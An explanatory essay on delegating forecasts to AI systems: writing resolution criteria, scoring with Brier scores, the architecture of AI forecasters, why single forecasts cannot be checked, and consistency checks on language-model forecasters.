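# Delegating forecasts to AI systems: resolution criteria, scoring rules and forecast logs

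## Forecasting questions, resolution and the use of AI forecasters

A delegated forecast is a prediction about a future event that a person asks an AI system to make, given as a probability or a numerical range. It may be the probability that a central bank cuts its interest rate next month, or a range for the number of cars a manufacturer will deliver this quarter. The system answers within minutes, and the person often has to act on the forecast before anyone knows the outcome.

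People worked out how to check forecasts long before AI systems made any. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting economic and political predictions from experts in a form he could verify, then waited to see which came true. The experts did barely better than chance, according to Harford (2026), *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock's later work identified a small group of skilled forecasters, whom he called superforecasters, and Good Judgment, a company he co-founded, now sells their forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting website, collects predictions from the public and runs tournaments for professionals and for AI systems. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability.

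All of them work with forecasting questions, which are questions about the future that the writer intends to have a definite answer by a stated date.

### The life of a forecasting question

The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, decides at scheduled meetings whether to change its target range for the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. A forecasting question about such a decision should specify the date. "Will the Fed cut rates soon?" is too vague, because "soon" could mean September or the end of the year. A better question is "Will the Federal Reserve lower its target range at the meeting that ends on 17 September 2025?" Metaculus requires absolute dates because many of its questions stay open for years, and a later reader may not know when "in the next 100 years" started.

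The writer then adds resolution criteria, which are written rules, fixed in advance, that specify which facts from which sources settle the question, and when. For this question, the criteria might be that it resolves Yes if the statement on the Federal Reserve's website after the meeting gives an upper limit below 4.50%, the limit in force that summer, and No otherwise. If the bank had cut its rate at an emergency meeting on 10 September and left it unchanged on the 17th, the correct answer to the question would have been No, but these criteria would have given Yes. The writer can find such flaws with the clairvoyance test, which checks that someone who could see the future could answer the question as written, with no further judgement. Metaculus' *Question Template* has space for a primary and a secondary source, and for fine print, where the writer can deal with the emergency meeting.

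Once the question opens, forecasters submit a probability from 0% to 100% that the answer will be Yes. On most platforms they can revise it as news comes in. The question closes before the outcome is due so that nobody can forecast, for example, a rate decision that has already been announced.

A reference forecast is one that anyone could have had while the question was open without asking a forecaster, such as a market price or a base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past). Skill means doing better than the reference forecast. For Federal Reserve decisions, the usual reference forecast is the price in financial markets. The *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and the superforecasters on a series of these decisions. It used a backtest, in which a system "forecasts" events whose outcomes are already known, with controls to keep later information out. According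 to Good Judgment's July 2026 post *Not So Fast*, the superforecasters held at 100% for a cut in September 2025, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90% before converging. Good Judgment has an interest in this comparison because the superforecasters are its product.

Resolution is the decision, made after the event, on what the answer to the question was. The resolver, which applies the resolution criteria, can be a person, a committee, a vote or an AI system. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, only the site's administrators may resolve a question, and they usually reject any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve. The rate question takes about one minute. The Federal Reserve lowered its range by a quarter of a point, so a resolver who opened the statement would enter Yes. If the bank had cancelled the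 meeting, the resolver might have annulled the question, which means closing it without an answer and scoring no forecasts on it.

The most common score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, calculated after the question resolves. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. On the September decision, a forecast of 100% scored 0 and one of 92% scored 0.0064. If the bank had left its rate unchanged, they would have scored 1 and about 0.85.

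The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

Calibration and discrimination can be measured only over many questions. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing what will happen. As Metaculus points out to its users, nobody can predict a coin flip, but it is easy to give the correct odds. Discrimination is how far a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. If a central bank cuts its rate at one meeting in four, a forecaster who says 25% before every meeting will be well calibrated but have no discrimination, and the forecasts will be of little use to someone deciding when to take out a mortgage. To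 measure either quality, the user needs a forecast log, a complete, time-stamped record of forecasts with their questions, criteria, outcomes and scores.

### Why forecasts come as numbers

This arithmetic doesn't work on forecasts made in words, which can also fail to tell the reader what the writer thinks. The best-known example comes from American intelligence. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the Policy Planning Staff, which had read the estimate, asked Sherman Kent, who helped to run the Office of National Estimates, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, because he and his colleagues had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent recounts the exchange in CIA's *Words of Estimative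 Probability*.

Kent then put the question to the members of his own board, who had all agreed to the wording, and they disagreed as widely as the readers had. Their figures ranged from 20% to 80%, according to an account by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin that Collins quotes in *Words of estimative probability*.

The problem extended beyond that board. CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that asked analysts and policy staff to attach odds to common phrases. For "serious possibility", the most frequent answer was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy staff, and only 49% of analysts and 55% of policy staff agreed to within ten points. The compilers classed the phrase as "no consensus", along with "possibly" and "could".

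Many people find a forecast of 11% for a candidate absurdly exact and conclude that the forecaster made it up. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Scott Alexander calls this one of the most common and worst objections to forecasting. Given enough questions, scores can show whether a forecaster's 11% carries more information than "about 10%". Alexander also expects the objection to fade when the number comes from a machine, because science fiction has taught people to imagine that machines think in percentages. If he is right, readers will accept an AI forecast more easily than a human one for a reason unrelated to its accuracy.

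### What an AI forecaster does between request and answer

An AI forecaster usually consists of a general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and a scaffold, a program that guides the model through research and then prompts it for a probability. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from FutureSearch, a company that sells such forecasts, advises users to supply the question, the full resolution criteria word for word, the resolution date, some background and any market price.

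Cassi, another company in the field, has described the next steps in its own system for the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a public benchmark that scores AI forecasters against each other and against people. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, sets out these steps, which the rate question can illustrate.

The system first breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them. For the September meeting, these might cover the latest inflation figures or public statements by the bank's voting members. The system then retrieves current pages through Tavily, a search service, and filters them for relevance and recency, which should remove articles about the European Central Bank or last year's meetings. Several models forecast from the remaining pages. In the version that Bastani and colleagues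 describe, these were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Another model analyses the reasoning behind the forecasts and produces one final probability.

For questions from prediction platforms, the system also compares its probability with the market price. If the two differ a lot, a model reviews the forecast and may adjust it. Cassi's entry scored nearly 0.01 Brier points better with this "crowd adjustment" than without it. The gain comes from the market price, though, and a person who asks about their own company's product launch doesn't have one. Good Judgment objects that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly repackage prices. In the *Financial Times* test, the AI system's explanation for its forecast of the April 2026 meeting was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

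The instructions Metaculus gives to the bots it runs itself illustrate what one of these model runs involves. The model receives the question, the background, the resolution criteria, a summary of the news and today's date. Before giving a probability, it has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. Metaculus also tells the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world changes slowly most of the time.

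Other developers arrange the parts differently. For its ForecastBench entry, xAI gave its Grok model the question and some search tools, then averaged eight forecasts. FutureSearch's system for Kalshi markets uses six research agents, one of which builds the case for Yes and another the case for No. The final forecast is the median of three subsequent model runs, and each question costs about $0.60. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes agents that choose each search based on previous results, and a supervisor agent that searches again to settle differences between them.

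Nearly all of these designs combine several forecasts, because errors that differ from run to run partly cancel. When Metaculus took the median forecast of its best bots in spring 2026, teams of two to ten came closer to the professionals than the best bot did alone, though the differences were within the noise. Teams of thirty or more, which included weaker bots, did clearly worse.

Developers disagree about whether to correct an AI system's final forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, a review of research on the subject, supports a correction known as Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past forecasts and their outcomes, then uses it to adjust new forecasts. On one set of tournament forecasts, it improved the bots' Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Cassi leaves this step out on the grounds that current models are already broadly well calibrated. Each approach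 may be right for the system it was used on, and a developer can find out which suits their own system only from a record of its resolved forecasts.

### Who offers AI forecasters, and what people use them for

Specialised startups, including FutureSearch, Mantic, Preseen and Cassi, sell the strongest systems or enter them in tournaments. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose chatbots were only about six months behind these systems in November 2026. By late 2026 the best AI forecasters did about as well as top human forecasters on the standard, clearly worded questions that tournaments use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that professionals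 led a team of the ten best bots, but not by a statistically significant margin.

Trading is the most obvious use. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, but could not do it again because it had already taken most of the easy money there. Part of the advantage is that a system can go through hundreds of small markets a week, which a person cannot do. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives examples from Preseen, a company he works with. Its agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents for one question, and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels.

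Other people want help with a decision. De Neufville argues that a single probability is of little use to them, because they need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it, and that it is practical for AI forecasters to explain both at length. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all take conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens first. Users should be more careful with these questions. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Harford argues that even if the forecasts were perfect, experts and decision makers would learn something by working through a forecast together that they would miss if they only received the number.

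Because AI forecasters are cheap, people also now ask for forecasts out of casual curiosity, which they rarely did before. After reading about a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections, Alexander wondered about its chances and asked FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording, but nobody can score the three forecasts until 2040.

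## Why a single forecast cannot be checked when it is delivered

If an AI system says there is a 70% chance that a supplier will deliver by 1 March, the user cannot check that forecast straight away, as they could check a piece of code by running it, because the outcome does not exist yet. When it does, that single outcome will be weak evidence about whether 70% was a good forecast. If the question was vague, people may also disagree about what the 70% referred to. These problems are independent, so solving one does not solve the others.

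### The outcome does not exist yet

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) write in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the best way to evaluate a forecaster is to run it on open questions, wait for the answers and then score it. That can take months or years, so developers often use backtests instead. A backtest gives results at once, but only for other questions, so the supplier forecast remains as uncertain as before.

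Backtests can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose a question written in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have resolved No. A system that can tell it is in a 2025 backtest can therefore work out the answer without forecasting anything. Paleka and colleagues examined two published sets of questions and found similar giveaways in at least 3.8% of one and at least 10% of the other. Date-limited web searches can also leak information from after the cutoff. A search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, ranked pages about American politics highly, although the date had no special political meaning until 2021.

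### One outcome barely tests a probability

Suppose one AI forecaster gave a 70% chance that the supplier would deliver by 1 March, another gave 60%, and the supplier delivered on time. The delivery favours the first forecaster by 7 to 6, the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that outcome. If the supplier had missed the date, the probabilities would have been 30% and 40%, which favours the second forecaster by 4 to 3.

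If the delivery is on time, a user who began with even odds on the 60% and 70% forecasts should raise the chance that the 70% one was right to 7/13, or about 54%. If the delivery is missed, that chance falls to 3/7, or about 43%. Either way, the user learns very little about which forecast was right.

A Brier score on one question cannot reliably show which forecaster is better. If the supplier's true chance of meeting the date is 70%, it will still miss 30% of the time. A forecaster who said 60% will then get a better score than one who said 70% (0.36 against 0.49, where lower is better), and a user who chose between them on that question alone would pick the worse one.

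A single outcome is more informative when the forecasts are further apart, especially if it is a surprise. If one forecaster says 90%, another says 50%, and we initially think each is equally likely to be right, our belief in the first rises from 50% to 64% if the event happens and falls to 17% if it doesn't. But one outcome can only refute forecasts of 0% and 100%. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 100% was wrong, while a forecast of 99% could still be right, though the outcome favors a rival forecast of 90% by 10 to 1.

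A forecast that comes true is much weaker evidence about the forecaster than one that fails, even if the forecaster was certain. Before the Federal Reserve cut rates in September 2025, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market price implied about 92%. The cut was evidence for the superforecasters' forecast over the market's by a ratio of only 25 to 23. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should therefore now give the superforecasters' a 52% chance of being the right one.

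Likelihood ratios multiply over independent questions, so evidence builds up, but separating a 70% forecaster from a 60% one at odds of 20 to 1 takes well over a hundred such questions on average. Paleka and colleagues point out that the result of the 2024 American presidential election influenced the answers to many questions about 2025, so those questions were not independent. A forecaster who assumed one winner would have had about an even chance of appearing highly skilled on all of them.

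### A vague question leaves the forecast undefined

Scott Alexander asked whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and FutureSearch put the probability at 7%. As he notes in his Astral Codex Ten post, "the rate of colds" could mean the total number of colds or the number of people who catch one in a given year. Suppose that by 2040 the total has fallen by 55% and the number of people who catch at least one has fallen by 30%. On the first reading, the event happened and the forecast gets a very bad Brier score of 0.86. On the second, it did not happen and the forecast gets an almost perfect 0.005. A user who had the total in mind would call the forecast a failure, and the company could reply that its system had forecast the number of people. They would have no way to settle who was right, even though they agreed on the facts about colds.

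Another difficulty, as the system explained, is that the United States does not routinely count colds across the population, and the pandemic distorted the figures for 2020 to 2026, which a resolver might need as the starting point.

AI systems often choose one interpretation of an ambiguous question without telling the user. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. The team collected two weeks of conversations between such an agent and three junior researchers. In 176 of the 203 cases where a researcher rephrased a question after seeing an answer, the new version added information missing from the original, most often its scope, such as the period or place. Wen and colleagues then removed details of this kind from benchmark questions and gave three agents both versions.

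The agents' answers to the vaguer versions met the original need less well. Their searches relied less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. The agents often went ahead without asking, even when they recognised that something was missing. But the share of citations that supported their claims hardly changed, so checking the citations would not have shown a user that the answers were worse.

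Models can often spot an ambiguity if asked to look for one, but *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that they answered ambiguous questions directly in the great majority of cases, and that supplying retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask what the user meant. AI forecasters retrieve documents before answering almost every question, so they probably also tend to answer without asking for clarification. Alexander's suggested prompt for ordinary chatbots deals with this by telling the model to rewrite a loose question as a proper forecasting question and confirm it with the user before proceeding.

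He also sees an advantage in questions that nobody can grade. Suppose a party wants to know whether a candidate would win if nominated. A conditional question may mislead it, because voters might choose that candidate only in an economic crisis, which would also change the party's chances. A user can instead ask an AI system to forecast only what the nomination itself would cause. The answer may be more useful, but no later event can show whether it was right, because only one nomination will take place.

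### What a user can inspect on delivery

A delegated forecast usually comes with sources and an explanation, which the user can examine immediately. This is worth doing because it can reveal good reasons to reject the forecast, but it cannot show that the forecast is good.

Facts and arithmetic are the easiest parts of an explanation to check. A user can open a source and find that the port strike it was cited for never happened. The explanation for the colds forecast listed several requirements that all had to be met, including effective products, regulatory approval and wide adoption. If a system gave these three probabilities of 40%, 50% and 35%, the user could confirm that they multiply to 7%. But the 35% for adoption is itself a forecast, so the user can't check whether it was sensible.

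A base rate is a useful comparison. If the supplier delivered 36 of its last 40 orders on time, a forecast of 70% needs a reason for being so far below the base rate of 90%. But good forecasts often depart from base rates. Paleka and colleagues describe a conclave with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. One forecaster matches the base rate by giving each cardinal 1%, while another gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to everyone else. If one of the five becomes pope, the second set of forecasts will clearly have been more useful, even though it looked worse against the base rate when it was delivered.

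If a market exists for the question, the user can also compare the forecast with the market price. A large gap may mean that the system made a mistake or that it found something the market missed, and the user cannot tell which from the gap alone. A small gap is not reassuring either, because the system may have copied the price. For this reason, Paleka and colleagues recommend that benchmarks measure how much better a system is than the crowd, rather than how closely it matches the crowd.

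Most people would judge a forecast by its written reasoning, but in one large study the quality of that reasoning was only weakly related to accuracy. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 55,000 forecasts with written explanations, made by people in a geopolitical tournament between 2011 and 2015. A language model scored each explanation for sixty features, such as the use of past frequencies or a tendency to oversimplify, and the researchers combined these scores into one measure of quality. Its correlation with the accuracy of the individual forecast was 0.19, so it accounted for about 4% of the variation. Some of this weakness must come from chance in the outcomes, since even an excellent forecast can score badly once. The measure was better at flagging likely poor forecasters than at picking out the best.

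On forecasts that both had rated, people's ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the automated measure. The human raters strongly favoured long explanations, although length had almost no relationship with accuracy. People wrote all of these explanations. AI systems can write a long, orderly explanation for any number, so a reader's impression of their reasoning is probably an even poorer guide to accuracy.

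### Consistency checks

A user can also ask the system related questions and see whether the probabilities are consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents ten such checks. Each compares the answers to logically related questions, asked separately, with a rule that correct probabilities must obey. For instance, the probabilities that the supplier will and will not deliver by 1 March must add up to 100%.

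Suppose the system gives 70% to the delivery question and 40% to a reworded version with the same meaning. If these were prices, a trader could buy a contract that pays $1 on delivery for 40 cents, sell an identical one for 70 cents, and keep 30 cents whatever the supplier did. Paleka and colleagues use this kind of guaranteed profit to measure how bad a violation is. In their version, the price moves as the trader buys and sells, because otherwise the trader could repeat the trick forever. The trader moves both prices to a common value p, and the profit is:

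- ln(p/0.7) + ln(p/0.4) if the supplier delivers
- ln((1 − p)/0.3) + ln((1 − p)/0.6) if it does not

When p is about 0.555, the trader makes about 0.095 either way. Paleka and colleagues count any profit of 0.01 or more as a violation, and 0.01 is roughly the profit available from a forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, most of them both with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The questions came from forecasting platforms and news articles, and all concerned events after the models' training data ended. A model generated the related questions, and another model call rejected sets that lacked the intended logical connection. For each check, the forecasters answered 200 sets of questions from the platforms and 300 from the news, except that one expensive model answered only 50 sets. The outcomes of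 the original questions were already known, so the researchers could compare each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score.

In the table, a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also had worse Brier scores. The last column shows how often forecasts by o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, contained a violation. Both columns list results for the platform questions first, then the news questions.

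| Check | Rule | Correlation with Brier score | o1-mini violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 / −0.36 | 58% / 52% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if A and B mean the same | 0.57 / 0.13 | 56% / 53% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 / 0.21 | 27% / 18% |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 / 0.02 | 65% / 57% |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 / 0.54 | 24% / 23% |
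| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 / −0.24 | 48% / 48% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 / 0.63 | 60% / 63% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 / 0.71 | 41% / 66% |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 / 0.75 | 30% / 54% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 / −0.11 | 47% / 45% |

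The two checks on chains of conditional probabilities tracked accuracy best. Others barely tracked it, and on news questions the forecasters that did better on negation had slightly worse Brier scores. Over all ten checks, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.62 on platform questions and 0.49 on news questions. But the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. Much of the link may therefore exist because better models are better at both consistency and forecasting. A second measure of inconsistency, based on a statistical test, correlated more strongly with Brier scores, at 0.85 and 0.66.

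Newer models are more consistent, though not uniformly. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models short records, such as an inspection log, from which the right probability could be calculated. Each model estimated the probability of an event directly, and also separately estimated the probability of each possible cause and of the event given each cause. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct estimate was on average within about two percentage points of the one calculated from the separate estimates. Some models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, had inconsistencies that remained when the questions were reworded. In every model, direct estimates with large inconsistencies had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those of consistent ones.

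A large inconsistency means that at least one answer is far from correct. If two answers should be equal but are 70% and 40%, at least one of them is 15 points or more from the correct probability. Agreement doesn't show that the answers are accurate, because two answers of 70% can both be 40 points too high.

Even when a check exposes a problem, the user may not know which forecast is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and by at least 5% at 50%. These can't both be right, and the obvious repair is to set both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the repair makes it worse. In the paper's tests, a language model without special training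 removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast improved the score by 9.3% and removed 82–90% of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score fell to 2.7%. An inconsistency seems to be most useful as a reason to go back to the evidence.

Passing the consistency checks is easier than forecasting well. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes "negation", "paraphrase" and "expected evidence". By the rules in the table, it also passes "consequence", "and", "or" and "and-or", for a total of seven out of ten. When they adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, it became more consistent on those checks, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models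 in its comparison already did very well on two simple consistency measures, so those measures can do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an extreme example of coherence without accuracy, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The paper tested fifteen models on stock returns and found that the guaranteed profit from betting against their inconsistent forecasts varied about a hundredfold, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models did tend to be more accurate. In the model studied most closely, asking all fourteen related questions in one prompt removed nearly all the incoherence. A user who wants to check coherence should therefore ask each question in a separate session, because a system given the questions together can make its numbers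 consistent without making them more accurate.

### Criteria, scores and waiting

The user has to clarify a vague question before the system makes a forecast. For the supplier question, the user can write down whether a partial shipment counts, which warehouse record decides the outcome, and what time on 1 March the question closes. The system can then forecast the event the user has in mind, and a resolver can later apply the same rules.

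A single outcome is weak evidence of how well a system forecasts, so the system needs to be scored over many questions. The company could log every supplier forecast at the time it requests it, so that the record includes the misses as well as the successes. No forecast can be scored until its outcome is known. A user who must act sooner can check how the same system has scored on questions that have already resolved, but if the forecast is about 2040, most of those questions may have taken only weeks or months to resolve.

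## How resolution criteria are written

Resolution criteria have to settle in advance how disputed outcomes will be judged. Suppose a company asks an AI system whether a supplier will deliver 500 pumps by 1 March. The supplier delivers 480 on 26 February and the other 20 at seven in the evening on 1 March, after the warehouse has closed. Three of those 20 are cracked. The buyer considers the delivery late, but the supplier considers it on time, with three returns.

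### What the criteria contain

Resolution criteria need to define the event. Metaculus tells writers to spell out every term on which the answer could hinge, and not to worry about being pedantic. For an order of pumps, "deliver" could mean that the supplier has handed them to a haulier, that the lorry has reached the warehouse, or that staff have inspected and accepted them. Amounts need units, and a question about "a price above $200" needs to state whether to adjust for inflation.

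The criteria also need to name a source that can confirm the event. Metaculus prefers numbers that a reliable publisher releases regularly and that anyone can look up. The resolver sees only the record, so the wording has to fit the way people keep it. For example, if a clerk might enter Monday evening's delivery on Tuesday morning, the criteria should say whether the arrival time or the entry time counts.

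Every deadline needs a time zone. If a laboratory in San Francisco publishes a result at 5 p.m. on 31 December 2026, it is already 1 a.m. on 1 January 2027 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and a question about "2026" could resolve either way. Metaculus asks question writers to put the date in the text of the question, because the "resolution date" also shown on the page is often just an estimate of when the answer will be known and is not binding. The closing time for forecasts is harder to set when the event has no fixed time, such as a rocket launch that can slip by weeks. The writer can then specify that the question closes retroactively, at some point before the launch began.

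The writer then covers edge cases, which for the pumps include damaged goods, split shipments and an order that the company cancels. Metaculus asks writers to imagine situations where the criteria would be hard to apply, and to say what happens in the plausible ones. It also asks them to provide a fallback in case the source stops publishing, and to consider how the criteria would work if something entirely unexpected happened.

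Finally, someone has to decide how the question resolves. On Metaculus, only administrators do this, and a question's criteria cannot leave the decision to its author or another user, who may have forecast on it. A company can follow the same principle by choosing a resolver who has no stake in the answer.

Put together, the criteria for the pumps might read:

> Will the supplier deliver all 500 pumps in order 1182 by 17:00 UTC on 1 March 2027? The question resolves Yes if the goods-received log at the Leeds warehouse lists at least 500 pumps from this order that arrived by that time and passed inspection by 8 March. Several shipments can make up the total. If the log is missing or incomplete, the signed delivery notes count instead. The resolver is the finance director, who has no part in choosing suppliers. If the company cancels or reduces the order before the deadline, the resolver annuls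 the question.

Under these criteria, the delivery described above resolves to No because 20 pumps came two hours late. It would also have resolved to No if they had come at noon, because only 497 pumps passed inspection. The buyer may find that harsh and prefer a threshold of 490, but should say so before the system forecasts, because a later change alters what the forecast was about. Metaculus strongly discourages changes once a question has opened for the same reason.

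If the user wants a range instead of a probability, the writer has to choose its limits. Metaculus advises limits wide enough that the true value is very unlikely to fall outside them, and no wider. If there is even a small chance that the value will fall beyond a limit, that limit should be open so that forecasters can put some probability past it.

Some questions cause problems however well they are written. Metaculus avoids questions where the published forecast could change the outcome, but private users often face them. If the system forecasts a 30% chance that the pumps will arrive on time, the buyer will probably call the supplier, the supplier may hurry, and a sensible forecast will then look bad. The buyer could add a condition to the question ("if we take no further action"), but then nobody can score the forecast once the buyer has called.

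### The clairvoyance test

The clairvoyance test checks whether a question is worded completely enough that someone who could see the future could answer it. Metaculus calls it "Phil Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test", and Tetlock made it familiar to forecasters, but the idea comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. Ronald Howard, the Stanford professor who named that field in the 1960s, used an imaginary clairvoyant to work out what information is worth. The most a decision maker would pay the clairvoyant to answer a question before choosing is the most that any real research on it could be worth. This works only if the clairvoyant can answer the question. A clairvoyant could tell a company whether its pumps will arrive by 1 March, but could not answer "Is this supplier reliable?" without knowing what the company means by reliable. Howard called the check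 on the wording the clarity test.

Metaculus gives "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" as an example of a question that does poorly on the clairvoyance test. Countries now seldom declare war and instead carry out "police actions" or "special military operations", so someone who could foresee every shot would still have to decide whether the fighting amounted to a war.

The usual remedy is to replace the broad question with several narrow ones. For "Will the US decline as a world power?", Metaculus suggests asking whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar will stop being the largest foreign exchange reserve currency, and whether the debt held by the public will exceed 200% of GDP. A clairvoyant could answer the first question at once, but the other two, as Metaculus phrases them, still need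 a date.

Probabilities for the three narrow questions do not combine into a probability of decline, and the answers may support different conclusions, since China could overtake the United States in GDP while the dollar kept its place. The user still has to judge what the answers mean together. But forecasters can be scored on each question, and two people who disagree about "decline" can at least find out which of the three they disagree about.

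A question can pass the clairvoyance test and still be impossible to resolve. A clairvoyant could answer "Will an employee take a pump home without anyone ever noticing?", but a resolver could not. The test only checks whether the event is clearly defined, so the writer has to check separately that a source will exist to resolve the question.

### Questions for a tournament

Tetlock's best-known use of such questions was in a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. IARPA put nearly 500 questions on world affairs to competing research teams, which had to submit forecasts every morning. All the teams answered the same questions at the same time, so their scores were comparable. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won the tournament.

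Most of the questions looked between a month and a year ahead. One from the first season was whether the European Union would officially make Serbia a candidate for membership by 31 December 2011. It was easy to resolve because the EU's leaders announce that decision at a summit. They postponed it in December and made Serbia a candidate on 1 March 2012, so the answer was No. A forecaster who was confident that Serbia would succeed "soon" was right about the politics but scored badly. Another early question was whether the London price of gold would exceed $1,850 an ounce at a stated hour on 30 September 2011.

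Official acts and published prices make good forecasting questions because their outcomes are recorded and leave little to dispute, but they are seldom what a policymaker most wants to know. Tetlock addressed this by building clusters of small questions around a large one, and Metaculus recommends the same approach.

### Six ways to miss the point

A question can resolve on an event that fits its wording but not its intention. *Best practices for question writing*, a page by the forecasting project Parallel Forecast, calls this a spurious resolution. One of its examples, adapted from a Good Judgment Project question, asks whether an incident in the South China Sea will cause loss of human life by a given year. The question's writer presumably had a clash between navies in mind, but the answer would also be Yes if a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat. The page's other example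 asks whether a government will nationalise an AI laboratory. That question would resolve Yes if the United States took over Ford to save its factories and Ford happened to have a self-driving research division.

Excluding accidents from the criteria would prevent the spurious answer in the fishing boat example, but it may give the resolver a harder decision, because governments often disagree about whether a collision at sea was an accident.

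Spurious resolution is one of six failure types on the page. The most familiar is ambiguity, which involves terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) that people use in different ways. Underspecification means that the criteria leave out a possible outcome. Suppose a question resolves Yes if an article in a reputable journal finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do, and an article then reports that the software does better in a few settings and worse in most others. The resolver doesn't know what to enter, even though every word of the criteria was clear. The writer could have prevented this by naming one set of recordings and one error rate.

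When a question has a trivial pathway, its criteria work but its answer depends on something the user does not care about. For example, someone who wants to know how fast AI is improving might ask when a program with no hardcoded knowledge will beat people at the video game Angry Birds. There is an annual competition, but few researchers take much interest in it. A forecaster will therefore spend most of the time estimating whether anyone with enough money and skill will try, and even an excellent forecast may tell the user nothing about AI.

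Failed parameter tuning means choosing a bad number for a question. For example, a forecast of whether global investment in AI research will stay below $100 trillion next year would be uninformative. Parallel Forecast thought that thresholds between about $30 billion and $100 billion would have been informative for 2020. Extreme values can also make the answer depend entirely on unusual cases. The date when machines can do 100% of jobs may be much later than the date for 99.999%, because some odd occupation is surprisingly hard to automate.

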